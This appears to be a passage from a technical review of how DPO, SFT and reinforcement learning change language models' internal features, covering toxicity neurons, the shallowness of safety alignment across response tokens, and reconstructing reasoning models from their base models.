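The most detailed research on how preference optimisation changes a model's internals concerns DPO, which trains a model on fixed pairs of better and worse responses. Much of it covers only toxic language.

### The DPO loss

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually starts by fitting a reward model r(x, y), which scores a response y to a prompt x. Developers then train the language model π to maximise the average of

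r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π_ref is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model. The second term averages to the KL divergence between the two models, so it penalises moving away from the reference, and β sets the size of the penalty.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. If π maximises this objective, then

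r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The language model therefore implies a reward of its own, which is high for responses that have become more likely than they were under the reference. A standard model of human choice gives the probability that people prefer y₊ to y₋ as s(r₊ − r₋), where s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The prompt term cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

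margin = β log [π(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x)],

loss = −log s(margin).

At the start of training, π equals π_ref, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β = 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 5 nats and lowers that of the rejected one by 15, the margin becomes 0.1 × (5 + 15) = 2 and the loss falls to 0.13.

The pull toward the reference model is indirect. The gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred response y₊ and lowers that of the rejected response y₋, with a strength of β × s(−margin), where s is the sigmoid function. This strength is 0.5β at the start and 0.12β at a margin of 2, so each pair has less influence as the model moves away from the reference in favour of y₊. Reaching a margin of 2 takes a change of 20 nats when β = 0.1, but only 4 nats when β = 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model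 could degenerate without this weighting. The loss never reaches zero, however, so the reference slows the model's movement but doesn't set a firm limit on it.

The margin also depends only on the difference between the two changes. If the preferred response loses 10 nats and the rejected one loses 30, the margin is again 2. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the likelihoods of both chosen and rejected responses can fall sharply after DPO. A model can therefore reduce the loss mainly by making the rejected responses less likely.

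### Toxic neurons that fire less

Lee and colleagues applied DPO directly to GPT-2 medium, which had no earlier fine-tuning. They built 24,576 preference pairs by having GPT-2 continue Wikipedia sentences. They generated the preferred continuation by always choosing the most likely token, and the rejected one by pushing GPT-2's activations toward their toxicity probe. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. The average toxicity score on the 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 21.7 to 23.3 on ordinary text.

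To see where the toxicity came from, Lee and colleagues looked for neurons whose value vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. One of them, in layer 19, raises the scores of swear words. Subtracting its value vector from the original model's last-layer activations lowered toxicity to 0.305.

DPO left these toxic value vectors in place. Every parameter, including the toxic neurons' keys, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original value. Yet the toxic neurons fired less on the same prompts. Since a neuron's activation is mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x) and its key kᵢ had hardly changed, the residual stream x must have changed.

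A small shift in the stream can greatly reduce a toxic neuron's activation. Suppose the neuron has the key k = (0.1, 1), the stream is x = (10, 1), and the nonlinearity is ReLU. The activation is 1 + 1 = 2. If DPO adds the shift δ = (0, −1.5), the stream becomes x′ = (10, −0.5) and the activation falls to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, although x and x′ have a cosine similarity of 0.99. If each unit of activation adds 2 to the score of an insult, the neuron's contribution falls from 4 to 1. The odds of the insult against any word the neuron doesn't affect are then about 20 times lower.

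In GPT-2, the shift was similar across prompts and came from many small changes in earlier layers. Most of the value vectors in those layers had moved in the opposite direction to the shift, but they still contributed to it because GPT-2's nonlinearity gives inactive neurons a slightly negative activation instead of zero. If a value vector changes by −0.001 along some direction and its neuron has an activation of −0.1, the change adds 0.0001 along that direction. Ten thousand such changes would add 1, even though each neuron's weights would barely change.

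Lee and colleagues suspect that the weights changed so little because of the penalty for diverging from the reference model. Their training settings would have kept the changes small anyway, because the learning rate was one millionth and 6,000 pairs in batches of four make only 1,500 steps.

The toxic neurons' activation strength changed while their value vectors stayed intact, as the common claim predicts. It is less clear whether the shift itself is an old feature or a new one, because Lee and colleagues did not test whether GPT-2 already used the shift's direction for something. The roughly uniform shift in Claude's emotion readings raised the same problem.

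### How much the toxic neurons explain

A neuron can fire less without causing the output to change. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, using GPT-2 medium and three larger base models with the same set of pairs. (Andrew Lee, who led the first study, is also an author.) In each original model, they took the 256 neurons most aligned with a toxicity probe and set each neuron's activation to its average value after DPO. If the first account were complete, this should have lowered toxicity about as much as DPO did.

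| Toxicity score | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Share of DPO's effect | 24% | 3% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| Four neuron groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| Activations edited, no training | 0.203 | 0.241 | 0.216 | 0.125 |

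(The GPT-2 scores differ from those in the first study because Yang and colleagues used another toxicity classifier.)

The toxic neurons explain only 2.5% to 24% of the effect, and the first account works best for the model on which Lee and colleagues developed it. The rest of the change is spread over all the MLP neurons. A neuron's contribution to toxicity is mᵢ(vᵢ · w), where w is the probe direction. After DPO, this contribution fell for 52–58% of neurons and rose for the rest, but the decreases outweighed the increases, so the total fell.

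Yang and colleagues divided the neurons whose contribution fell into four groups, according to whether the value vector points toward or away from toxicity and whether the original activation was positive or negative. Here is an invented example of each, in which vᵢ · w is 0.5 or −0.5:

| Value vector | Original activation | Change in mᵢ | Change in contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward toxicity | Positive | 2.0 → 1.8 | 1.0 → 0.9 |
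| Toward toxicity | Negative | −0.10 → −0.12 | −0.05 → −0.06 |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | 2.0 → 2.2 | −1.0 → −1.1 |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | −0.12 → −0.10 | 0.06 → 0.05 |

The first account covers only the top row. In GPT-2, 7% of the neurons whose contributions fall are in that row, and 90% have negative activations. In Llama, each group contains about a quarter of these neurons.

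Patching all four groups together lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and 85–94% as much in Llama and Gemma. This is weaker evidence than it seems that MLP activations explain DPO's effect, because the groups include only neurons whose activations shifted in the direction that reduces toxicity. Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation between how a neuron's activation shifted and how well it aligned with the probe, and they describe the shifts as largely random. If we fine-tuned a model on something unrelated and kept only the shifts that happened to point away from toxicity, that would probably lower toxicity too. Patching every neuron at once, including those that shifted toward toxicity, would be a fairer test.

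The 2.5–24% range may also be too low. In Llama, the four groups reduce the projection on the probe by similar amounts, but patching them one after another produced 3%, then another 9%, 29% and 44% of DPO's effect. The later groups may matter more, or the toxicity score may barely change until the total change in the projection is large. In the second case, patching any small set of neurons alone would understate its role. Restoring the toxic neurons' old activations in the DPO model would help show which explanation is right.

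### Copying the effect without training

Yang and colleagues also tried to reproduce the effect of DPO without using anything from the DPO-trained model. In each of the four combinations of direction and sign, they took the 55% of neurons most strongly aligned with or against the probe and changed their activations by 1%, leaving the weights unchanged. Neurons adding to toxicity then added slightly less, and neurons subtracting from it subtracted slightly more. As the last row of the first table shows, this matched DPO's toxicity score in Llama and gave a lower score than DPO in the other three models.

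A 1% change can have such a large effect because large contributions nearly cancel. For example, if some neurons add 50 along the toxic direction and others subtract 49, the total is 1. After the edit, they add 49.5 and subtract 49.49, so the total is only 0.01.

After the edit, the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped less with the real text. For Llama, the overlap score (F1) fell from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO. The edit shows that small, coordinated changes in activation are enough to reduce toxicity, but not that DPO works in the same way, since DPO does not move every one of the chosen neurons in the useful direction.

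In another version of the edit, Yang and colleagues replaced the probe with the difference between the average token vectors of five swear words and of five friendly words such as "hello" and "peace", and got similar results. A direction taken from the pre-trained token vectors is therefore enough to get most or all of DPO's reduction in toxicity. This is good evidence that a model can learn this behaviour by reweighting features it already has, whether or not DPO also builds new ones.

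Much of the first account still holds. DPO leaves the toxic value vectors almost unchanged, their neurons fire somewhat less, and many tiny weight changes add up to a shift in the residual stream. But the account is wrong that this reduced firing is the main reason toxicity falls. Which neurons count as toxic also depends on the direction chosen to represent toxicity. When Yang and colleagues described toxicity in GPT-2 with three directions instead of one, about 75% of value vectors pointed toward toxicity along at least one of them and away from it along another.

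*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) reports that safety depends on a sparse set of neurons. It ranked neurons by how much their activations changed between models. Patching about 20,000 of them from a DPO model into its SFT version recovered more than 90% of DPO's improvement in safety, while patching random neurons had no effect. This is compatible with the toxic-neuron result, because 20,000 neurons are a small fraction of the model's total but almost 80 times as many as the 256 toxic neurons.

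### Safety training on harmful requests

Swear words are toxic in nearly any context, but whether a request is harmful often depends on the combination of task and subject. Designing a bomb is harmful, while designing a bicycle or describing the history of bombs is not. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, modelled this with an artificial language in which each input pairs a task with material to perform it on. They first trained small transformers to follow the instructions. They then trained them to give a fixed "null" answer to unsafe combinations, using supervised training, DPO or a method that directly penalises the unsafe answer.

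All three methods separated the activations for safe and unsafe inputs into two clusters. In the last layers, the weight change ΔW acted mostly on unsafe inputs and had almost no effect on safe ones. Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. DPO separated the clusters more widely than supervised training did. However, scaling up the supervised model's weight change, using W + αΔW with α above 1, also improved that model. The two methods therefore seem to differ partly in how far they move the weights.

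The result most relevant to whether training builds new features is that the outputs of ΔW lay mainly in directions that the original matrix W could hardly produce. This doesn't by itself show that new features formed, because W is the first matrix of an MLP, and its outputs are inputs to neurons, not directions in the residual stream. An MLP usually has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so W can reach at most a quarter of the dimensions of its output space. Even a random direction would have about 87% of its length (√0.75) outside the part W can reach. The matrix's shape doesn't fully explain the result, since the effect was larger in the safety-trained models than in a comparison model with ordinary instruction training. But a new pattern of inputs could just make old neurons fire in a new combination, with each still writing along its old value vector.

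### Depth within a response

Safety training also acts unevenly across a response. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B the same 330 harmful requests with harmful answers already written. The per-token KL divergence between the predictions of each model's two versions was much higher at the first few tokens of the answer than later on.

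When Qi and colleagues started the base models' replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Pre-training had evidently taught both models how to continue a refusal, so post-training mainly had to make them begin one. This fits the Gemma crosscoder results, in which the base and chat models differed most over tokens 2 to 10.

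Qi and colleagues suggest that the training data encourages this shortcut, because people rarely write examples in which a reply starts to comply and then refuses. In online reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever samples a harmful opening, so it is rarely trained to recover from one.

DPO's rejected responses contain harmful text at every position, but the loss sums the changes in log-probability over the whole response. With β = 0.1, lowering the log-probability of each of the first three tokens by 7 nats gives a margin of 2.1, and the gradient on all later tokens becomes much weaker. DPO could therefore also produce shallow changes, although the loss doesn't require them.

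The same kind of loss can have shallow or deep effects, depending on how developers apply it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that trains in stages, and measured how strongly each suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe responses. Across three models, total suppression was about three times as large with staged training. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with staged training.

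A model can still represent harm late in a response when safety training has changed its output only shallowly, even if that representation has little effect on the next word. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn partway through responses and fitted probes to the activations there. Harmful and harmless responses became easier to tell apart as they went on, and the difference was much clearer at the markers than at the generated words. Many of the chat-only latents in Gemma also fired on such markers. Further training can undo this shallow safety training.

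### From toxicity to helpfulness

The toxicity experiments are an unusually favourable case for an explanation based on one shift. For a single choice between two next tokens, DPO pushes the final activation vector along the difference between their token vectors, just as pre-training did with "are" and "is". If every pair contrasts a neutral word with a swear word, these differences point in similar directions, so one shift helps with all of them. The toxicity pairs were even more uniform, because the researchers made every rejected text by pushing activations toward the same probe.

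Preferences about helpfulness vary more. One pair of responses might contrast a right number with a wrong one, and another a clear explanation with a rambling one. *MetaSteer* (2026) points out that the pushes from different pairs need not share a direction when the tokens vary, and that for whole responses, the description of training as a push is exact only at the point where the two responses first differ. A single fixed shift also can't represent behaviour that depends on context.

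In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn this kind of preference using only its existing features. They froze the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and trained a small adapter that could only raise or lower the latents of an existing SAE at one layer. They trained the adapter on UltraFeedback, a large set of varied responses rated by an AI model, using the SimPO loss, a relative of DPO that has no reference model.

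Using existing features, the adapter reduced the loss about as much as full training did, but it made the outputs much worse. In the 2B model, the loss fell from 6.99 to 2.58 with the adapter, compared with 2.19 when SimPO could change all the weights. In the 9B model, the adapter reached 2.46, lower than the 2.74 of full training. But with the adapter, the 9B model's win rate on a test of open-ended answers fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and its score on school mathematics fell from 76% to zero. The fully trained 9B model still scored 78% on the mathematics test.

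Ferrao and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to the missing penalty for moving away from the original model. That can't be the whole explanation, because full SimPO training also lacks this penalty. Restricting the change to one layer and an imperfect dictionary probably contributed. A model can reach a low preference loss using old features without becoming a better assistant, so a test of premise 3 has to compare behaviour as well as losses.

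The adapter also relied heavily on features for formatting and style. Switching off its changes to those features raised the loss in the 2B model from 2.58 to 5.12, whereas switching off its changes to features for honesty, safety and ethics raised it only to 2.63. The gap was smaller in the 9B model, where the losses were 3.21 and 2.67 respectively. A language model sorted the features into these categories, and its labels agreed only moderately with human ones. The adapter may also have relied on style more than ordinary training would. Still, if raters tend to favour well-formatted answers, much of what people call training for helpfulness could be making formatting features fire more strongly.

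In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) updated the weights of three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using six preference methods and versions of UltraFeedback. With every method, their crosscoders classified most features as shared between the original and trained models. However, DPO rotated some of the shared features, and in the Llama and Qwen models it made preferred and rejected responses harder for a linear probe to distinguish. Two other methods, KTO and GRPO, made them easier to distinguish.

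This is some evidence that helpfulness training changes more than the strength of features, and that the choice of algorithm matters even with similar data. But DPO changed the models' average scores on a conversation test by at most 0.14 points out of 10, so there was little new behaviour for the rotations to explain. Sinha and colleagues also didn't intervene on the rotated features to test whether they affect the output.

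The direction of the weight changes also depends on the preference. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DPO updates for helpfulness and for verbosity were nearly orthogonal in most layers. Unrelated updates in a space this large would usually be nearly orthogonal by chance, so this doesn't show that each preference has its own feature. It does mean we can't assume that DPO learns the same shift from other preferences as it does from toxicity pairs.

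The evidence about character is less direct, because neither the emotion study of Claude nor the persona study of Olmo 3 separated the effect of preference optimisation from the effects of other training or different data. Pairs that always contrast the same trait, such as polite and rude replies, resemble the toxicity pairs, and a common shift might account for much of what a model learns from them. Training a model to be gentle with a grieving user and blunt about a flawed proof would require changes that depend on the context.

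## Reinforcement learning on tasks compared with imitation and preference optimisation

"Preference training" and "task training" usually differ in both target and algorithm. The target is what training rewards, either responses that people prefer or results that a program can check. The algorithm determines whether the model imitates given responses, learns from fixed pairs, or learns from responses it samples itself. Developers can combine targets and algorithms freely, for example by running DPO on pairs of right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems.

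### One gradient, different data and coefficients

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, write the updates of all these methods in one form. Leaving out a factor for the length of the response, each method changes the model's weights in the direction

average over (q, y) from D of Σ aₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

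where q is a prompt, y is a response and the sum runs over the response's tokens. The gradient ∇ log π is the change in the weights that most increases the probability of a token. The methods differ only in D, the source of the responses, and in aₜ, the coefficient on each token:

| Method | Who writes the responses | Coefficient aₜ |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or another model, in advance | 1 |
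| DPO | People or models, in advance and in pairs | β s(−margin) if preferred, −β s(−margin) if rejected |
| GRPO | The current model, during training | advantage + β(π_ref/π − 1) |

Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an online method that samples several responses to each prompt and scores them. In its simplest form, a response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight solutions are correct, and a correct solution earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. Every token then has an advantage of 0.75 in a correct solution and −0.25 in a wrong one. If all eight solutions are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A separate term in the training objective pulls the model toward the reference model.

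The target affects this update only through the coefficients and the choice of prompts. Two rewards that give a response the same advantage have the same effect on the weights, whether they come from a mathematics checker or a model of human preferences.

The source of the responses affects how strongly training reinforces unlikely tokens. Training that makes a token more likely pushes up its logit with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. Suppose a teacher's solution contains a token that the model gives a probability of 1%. SFT pushes that token up with a strength of 0.99 every time it trains on the solution. An online method samples the token only once in 100 tries on average, so with the same coefficient the average push is 100 times weaker. Online training therefore favours responses that the model can already write. It may still build new features, because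 the model could need them to write those responses reliably.

Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, varied the source of the responses used in reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B. Training only on the current model's responses gave better test results and made solutions grow longer more quickly than also using responses from earlier versions. They also observed that base models can already perform individual reasoning steps, such as checking a result, and that reinforcement learning combines these into a longer process, though all of this evidence concerns only the models' behaviour.

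### What each study varies

Most studies of the models' internals use a checkable target. Zhang and colleagues compare models before and after GRPO, DPO or PPO (an older online method), all on mathematics. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning with models trained by distillation, which means imitating a stronger model's solutions. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) trains the same base model both ways. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) uses SFT, DPO and GRPO on one model and tests whether it follows the text in its prompt over its memory.

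| Algorithm | Target: preferences | Target: a checkable result |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | – | Venhoff and colleagues (distilled models), Shi, Han and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, Gupta and Gupta |
| Fixed data, such as pairs | Lee and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, Sinha and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues (one pair of models), Chen and colleagues, Gupta and Gupta |
| Online sampling | Sinha and colleagues | Venhoff and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, Shi, Han and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, Gupta and Gupta |

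None of these studies covers both preferences and checkable results. Each can show how the algorithm matters for one of these targets, but not whether the two targets change a model differently under the same algorithm. Comparing the toxicity experiments with the mathematics experiments can't show this either, because they also differ in models, data and measurement methods.

### Several objectives from one starting model

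Chen and colleagues found that SFT clearly changed which SAE latents fire together in Qwen3-1.7B, and they ran the same test on DPO. After 29 steps, the DPO models' lists of latents that fire together differed from the base model's by only 3.2–3.6%, about half as much as the SFT models' lists did. Two DPO runs with different random seeds differed from each other by 3.0–3.3%, so DPO's effect was barely distinguishable from noise. The effect did not grow between 12 and 60 steps.

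GRPO may have had an effect that the test didn't detect. The GRPO-trained models did get better at the task, and the test could miss a small change that all the runs share. The GRPO runs also updated all the weights for 100 to 300 steps, whereas the SFT and DPO runs used LoRA.

In the same study, a few latents account for a large share of all the joint firing in both the base model and the GRPO model. In the base model, the top 1% of active latents in the later layer account for 42.7%. Someone who examined only the GRPO model might wrongly attribute this concentration to GRPO.

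In Gupta and Gupta's experiments, DPO changed the model's behaviour most. They started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and gave it passages that contradicted facts it had memorised. Among answers that matched either the passage or the memorised fact, the original model followed the passage 55.8% of the time. Five versions of GRPO raised this rate by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points, SFT on examples with conflicts raised it by 6.2, and DPO raised it by 8.7. On the dataset that supplied DPO's training pairs, DPO raised the rate from 58.6% to 96.4%.

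GRPO training did have an effect, since the model's score on ordinary question answering, which most versions rewarded, rose from 44.2 to 56.3. But the version that directly rewarded the answer given in the passage gained only 0.8 points. The recipes also differed in data and length of training, so the results don't reliably show which algorithm is better.

Models trained with the different recipes largely relied on the same components. Gupta and Gupta disabled each of the 336 attention heads in turn and listed the eight that mattered most for following the passage. In every trained model they tested, seven or eight of these were the same as in the original model. None of them were among the most important heads for recalling memorised facts.

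They also computed a direction from the original model, before any training, by taking its average activation when it followed the passage and subtracting the average when it followed its memory. Adding this direction to the original model made it follow the passage 10.9 points more often than adding a random vector did. At a strength that caused no serious side effects, the direction reproduced 35% of DPO's gain.

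Subtracting the direction is less informative because it removed more of the behaviour than training had added. The SFT model then followed the passage only 26.7% of the time, well below the original model's rate. The experiment shows that the old direction still controls the behaviour, but not that the whole gain depends on it. The original model had already been through post-training, so the direction may not come from pre-training.

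Shi, Han and colleagues found a clearer difference between imitation and reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics problems, using a teacher's full solutions for SFT and only the correctness of the final answer for reinforcement learning. On a mathematics test, Qwen3-4B-Base's score rose from 26.0% to 68.4% with SFT and to 77.0% with reinforcement learning. On a science quiz, its score fell from 78.5% to 51.8% with SFT but rose to 89.5% with reinforcement learning.

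Most latents were shared in crosscoders that compared each trained model with its base. SFT produced many latents whose directions were at least four times as long in the trained model as in the base, while reinforcement learning produced few. However, these crosscoders used the penalty that made strengthened old features look new in the Gemma chat model. The comparison is still good evidence that imitating a teacher changes activations more than reinforcement learning does, but weaker evidence that it builds more features.

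To find out why reinforcement learning also helped on other tasks, Shi, Han and colleagues looked for latents that became more active on questions that only the trained model answered correctly. Across five tasks, 50 such latents recurred in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one. Setting them to zero made the trained models get 14–46% of these questions wrong. Amplifying them in the base models produced correct answers to 12.5–56% of the questions.

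The base models' later layers can evidently respond to these directions, which fits reweighting. The size of the effect is harder to judge, because the base models had answered all of these multiple-choice questions wrongly. A disturbance that made a model guess again among four options would also correct about a quarter of its answers.

In Sinha and colleagues' comparison of six preference algorithms, online and offline methods did not differ consistently in how they changed a model's internals. GRPO, which samples online, and KTO, which uses fixed data, both made preferred and rejected responses easier to distinguish. PPO also samples online but changed little, as did SimPO, which uses fixed pairs. ORPO, which also uses fixed pairs, made the responses harder to distinguish, as DPO did. ORPO also cut the Llama model's conversation score from 6.33 to 2.12, so its internal changes may partly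 reflect damage.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can also change behaviour that people associate with preference training. In Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 models, Gupta and colleagues measured how much a misleading hint raises the probability of the answer it suggests. The effect grew from the DPO version to the final reinforcement learning version in 12 of 13 comparisons.

In two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they then replaced each version's attention patterns in six middle layers with those the other version had produced on the same prompt. This moved the hint's effect 61–73% of the way to the other version's level, so most of the change depends on where these layers attend. Swapping the patterns in random sets of six layers that excluded those with the most important heads moved it less than 30% of the way. The experiment doesn't show which features guide the attention, or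 whether any are new.

### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

Venhoff and colleagues tried to recreate reasoning models by steering their base models, a method they call constructive model diffing. It has three steps:

1. **Sort the reasoning into categories.** They averaged the reasoning model's activations over each sentence of its solutions and trained a very small SAE on the averages. The SAE had only 5 to 15 latents, each meant to represent a broad kind of step, such as verifying a result or backtracking.
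2. **Fit category vectors.** They ran the base model on the reasoning model's solutions and found the tokens where the two models' predictions differed. The most active latent in the reasoning model gave each of these tokens a category. They then trained one steering vector per category, and a small network to set its strength, so that the base model would predict the reasoning model's token.
3. **Run the hybrid model.** When both models predict the same next token, the hybrid writes it. When they disagree, the reasoning model's most active latent selects a category vector. The hybrid adds this vector to the base model's activations, about 37% of the way through its layers, and writes the token that the steered base model predicts.

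Retraining the SAE for one model with five different seeds gave closely matching latents 93% of the time, far more often than with large SAEs. The measure of success is the share of the improvement that the hybrid recovers:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning − base).

For the largest model trained by reinforcement learning, the base scored 69.5% on school mathematics (GSM8K), the hybrid 95.5% and the reasoning model 97.2%, so the recovery was about 94%. Here are the results for all nine pairs on GSM8K, on 500 competition problems (MATH500) and on 1,000 further competition problems:

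| Reasoning model | Base model | GSM8K | MATH500 | Further problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reinforcement learning** | | | | | |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | Qwen2.5 | 83% | 95% | 107% | 95% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Qwen2.5 | 71% | 83% | 88% | 81% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Qwen2.5 | 88% | 50% | 49% | 62% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Qwen2.5 | 94% | 60% | 49% | 68% |
| **Distillation** | | | | | |
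| R1-Distill 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math | −3% | 6% | −9% | −2% |
| R1-Distill 8B | Llama 3.1 | −3% | 1% | −6% | −3% |
| R1-Distill 14B | Qwen2.5 | 22% | 18% | 15% | 19% |
| R1-Distill 32B | Qwen2.5 | 32% | 15% | 13% | 20% |
| **Both** | | | | | |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5 | 29% | 14% | 16% | 20% |

Recovery averages about 76% for the models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for the others. The others include QwQ-32B, which went through SFT on worked reasoning and then reinforcement learning. The four purely distilled models average 8.5%.

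The 32-billion-parameter models give the most useful comparison because all three reasoning models started from Qwen2.5-32B and ended with similar scores. Steering the base model with the vectors for Open-Reasoner-Zero raised its MATH500 score from 61% to 82%, while the vectors for either of the other two raised it only to 66%. So a larger gap in scores between the base and reasoning models can't explain the difference.

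Venhoff and colleagues also replaced parts of the method with random choices in two of the reinforcement learning pairs. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap on two tests. Choosing the category at random reduced this to 20–28%, and using random directions of the same length made the hybrid worse than the base model. The gain therefore depends on which vectors are used, even though the hybrid steers only 5–12% of tokens in these pairs.

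In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while distillation teaches it new ones. The paper's lay summary calls these "genuinely new skills". If they are right, reinforcement learning mainly changes when existing features activate.

The evidence on both sides is weaker than this suggests. All four reinforcement learning models belong to one family and started from Qwen2.5, and Qwen's mid-training included a lot of reasoning material. A base model trained on less of this material, such as Llama, might not have the same steps available.

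The hybrid also depends on the reasoning model at every disputed token, both to determine that the base model needs steering and to select the category. If reinforcement learning had built a new feature that detects mistakes and triggers backtracking, the hybrid would still benefit from it, because the category comes from the reasoning model's activations. High recovery therefore shows that the base model can carry out the steps when steered, but it doesn't rule out that learning when to take them required new features.

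The category vectors may not be features the base model already had, either. Venhoff and colleagues trained them to make the base model produce the reasoning model's tokens, so the vectors' success shows that the base model's later layers respond to these directions, but it doesn't show that the base model ever used them by itself.

The failure to reconstruct the distilled models doesn't prove that they have new mechanisms. A distilled model might rely on old features in several layers, or on more kinds of step than 15 vectors at one layer can represent. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the way they fitted the vectors could be responsible for the failure. They suggest that recovery was higher for the larger distilled models because larger base models already have more of the teacher's methods, but they didn't test this separately.

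Researchers disagree about what imitation does. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* reports that SFT on worked reasoning repurposes features shared with the base model and suppresses others. Preventing training from changing the shared features eliminated the improvement in reasoning, while preventing changes to the features found only in the base model did not. By contrast, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites a circuit analysis in which SFT and distillation brought many new attention heads into use and GRPO brought in far fewer. Both findings could be true if the newly recruited heads mostly work with features the base model already had.

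### Stronger connections after reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues measured how much each connection inside a model matters before and after further training. If an earlier component adds the output O to the residual stream, and H is the stream where a later component reads it, the score of the connection is

I = −∇L(H) · O.

Here L is the loss and ∇L(H) is its gradient with respect to H. The score estimates how much the loss would rise if the later component stopped receiving O. Wang and colleagues' score for circuits is similar, but it compares two inputs instead of removing the signal.

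As the loss, Zhang and colleagues used how unlikely each model finds the first part of its own solution. They kept only problems that both versions solved in a similar number of tokens, and averaged the absolute scores over all connections to get what they call activation intensity. Here are the results for the longest stretch of each solution that they tested, in units of 10⁻⁴:

| Test | DeepSeek-Math, GRPO | Mistral, PPO | Qwen2.5, DPO |
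|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.76 → 6.52 (+13%) | 3.01 → 3.60 (+20%) | 4.94 → 4.90 (−1%) |
| College Math | 5.87 → 5.99 (+2%) | 3.87 → 4.47 (+16%) | 3.71 → 3.53 (−5%) |

They conclude that online reinforcement learning makes connections stronger and more diverse, and that DPO has a much smaller effect. The increase under GRPO is not very robust, since it was only 2% on College Math and became a small decrease when they used shorter stretches of the solutions.

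Activation intensity multiplies an output by a gradient, so despite its name it does not measure how strongly features fire. If the output O is (2, 0) and the gradient is (−0.1, 0), the score is 0.2. If training then changes only the gradient, to (−0.12, 0), the score rises by 20% although nothing fires more strongly. The gradient also depends on the model's confidence, because its size at a token's logit is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. A model that came to assign lower probabilities to its own tokens could show higher scores throughout.

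In *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) raise the related objection that a component can be active without being responsible for what training improved. They estimated how slightly increasing or decreasing each component's output would change the probability of correct solutions. The components' relative activity was almost the same across different kinds of task, but their influence on the correct solutions varied much more.

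The comparison with DPO uses only one pair of models, which also differs from the others in its base model and earlier training. Its DPO training was on mathematics, so even a reliable difference would be evidence about the algorithm, not about the effect of training on preferences rather than tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling, because online methods keep exposing the model to new solutions of its own, while DPO's pairs stay fixed for long periods. That is plausible, but a proper test would require training the same starting model on the same problems, once with GRPO and once with DPO.

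### Which weights change

Studies of the weights at first seemed to show a sharp difference between reinforcement learning and imitation. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, by Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), compared released models before and after each training stage. SFT left only 6–15% of weights unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning, a term they also use for DPO and similar methods, left 68.5–96% unchanged. In the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, DPO left 81% unchanged.

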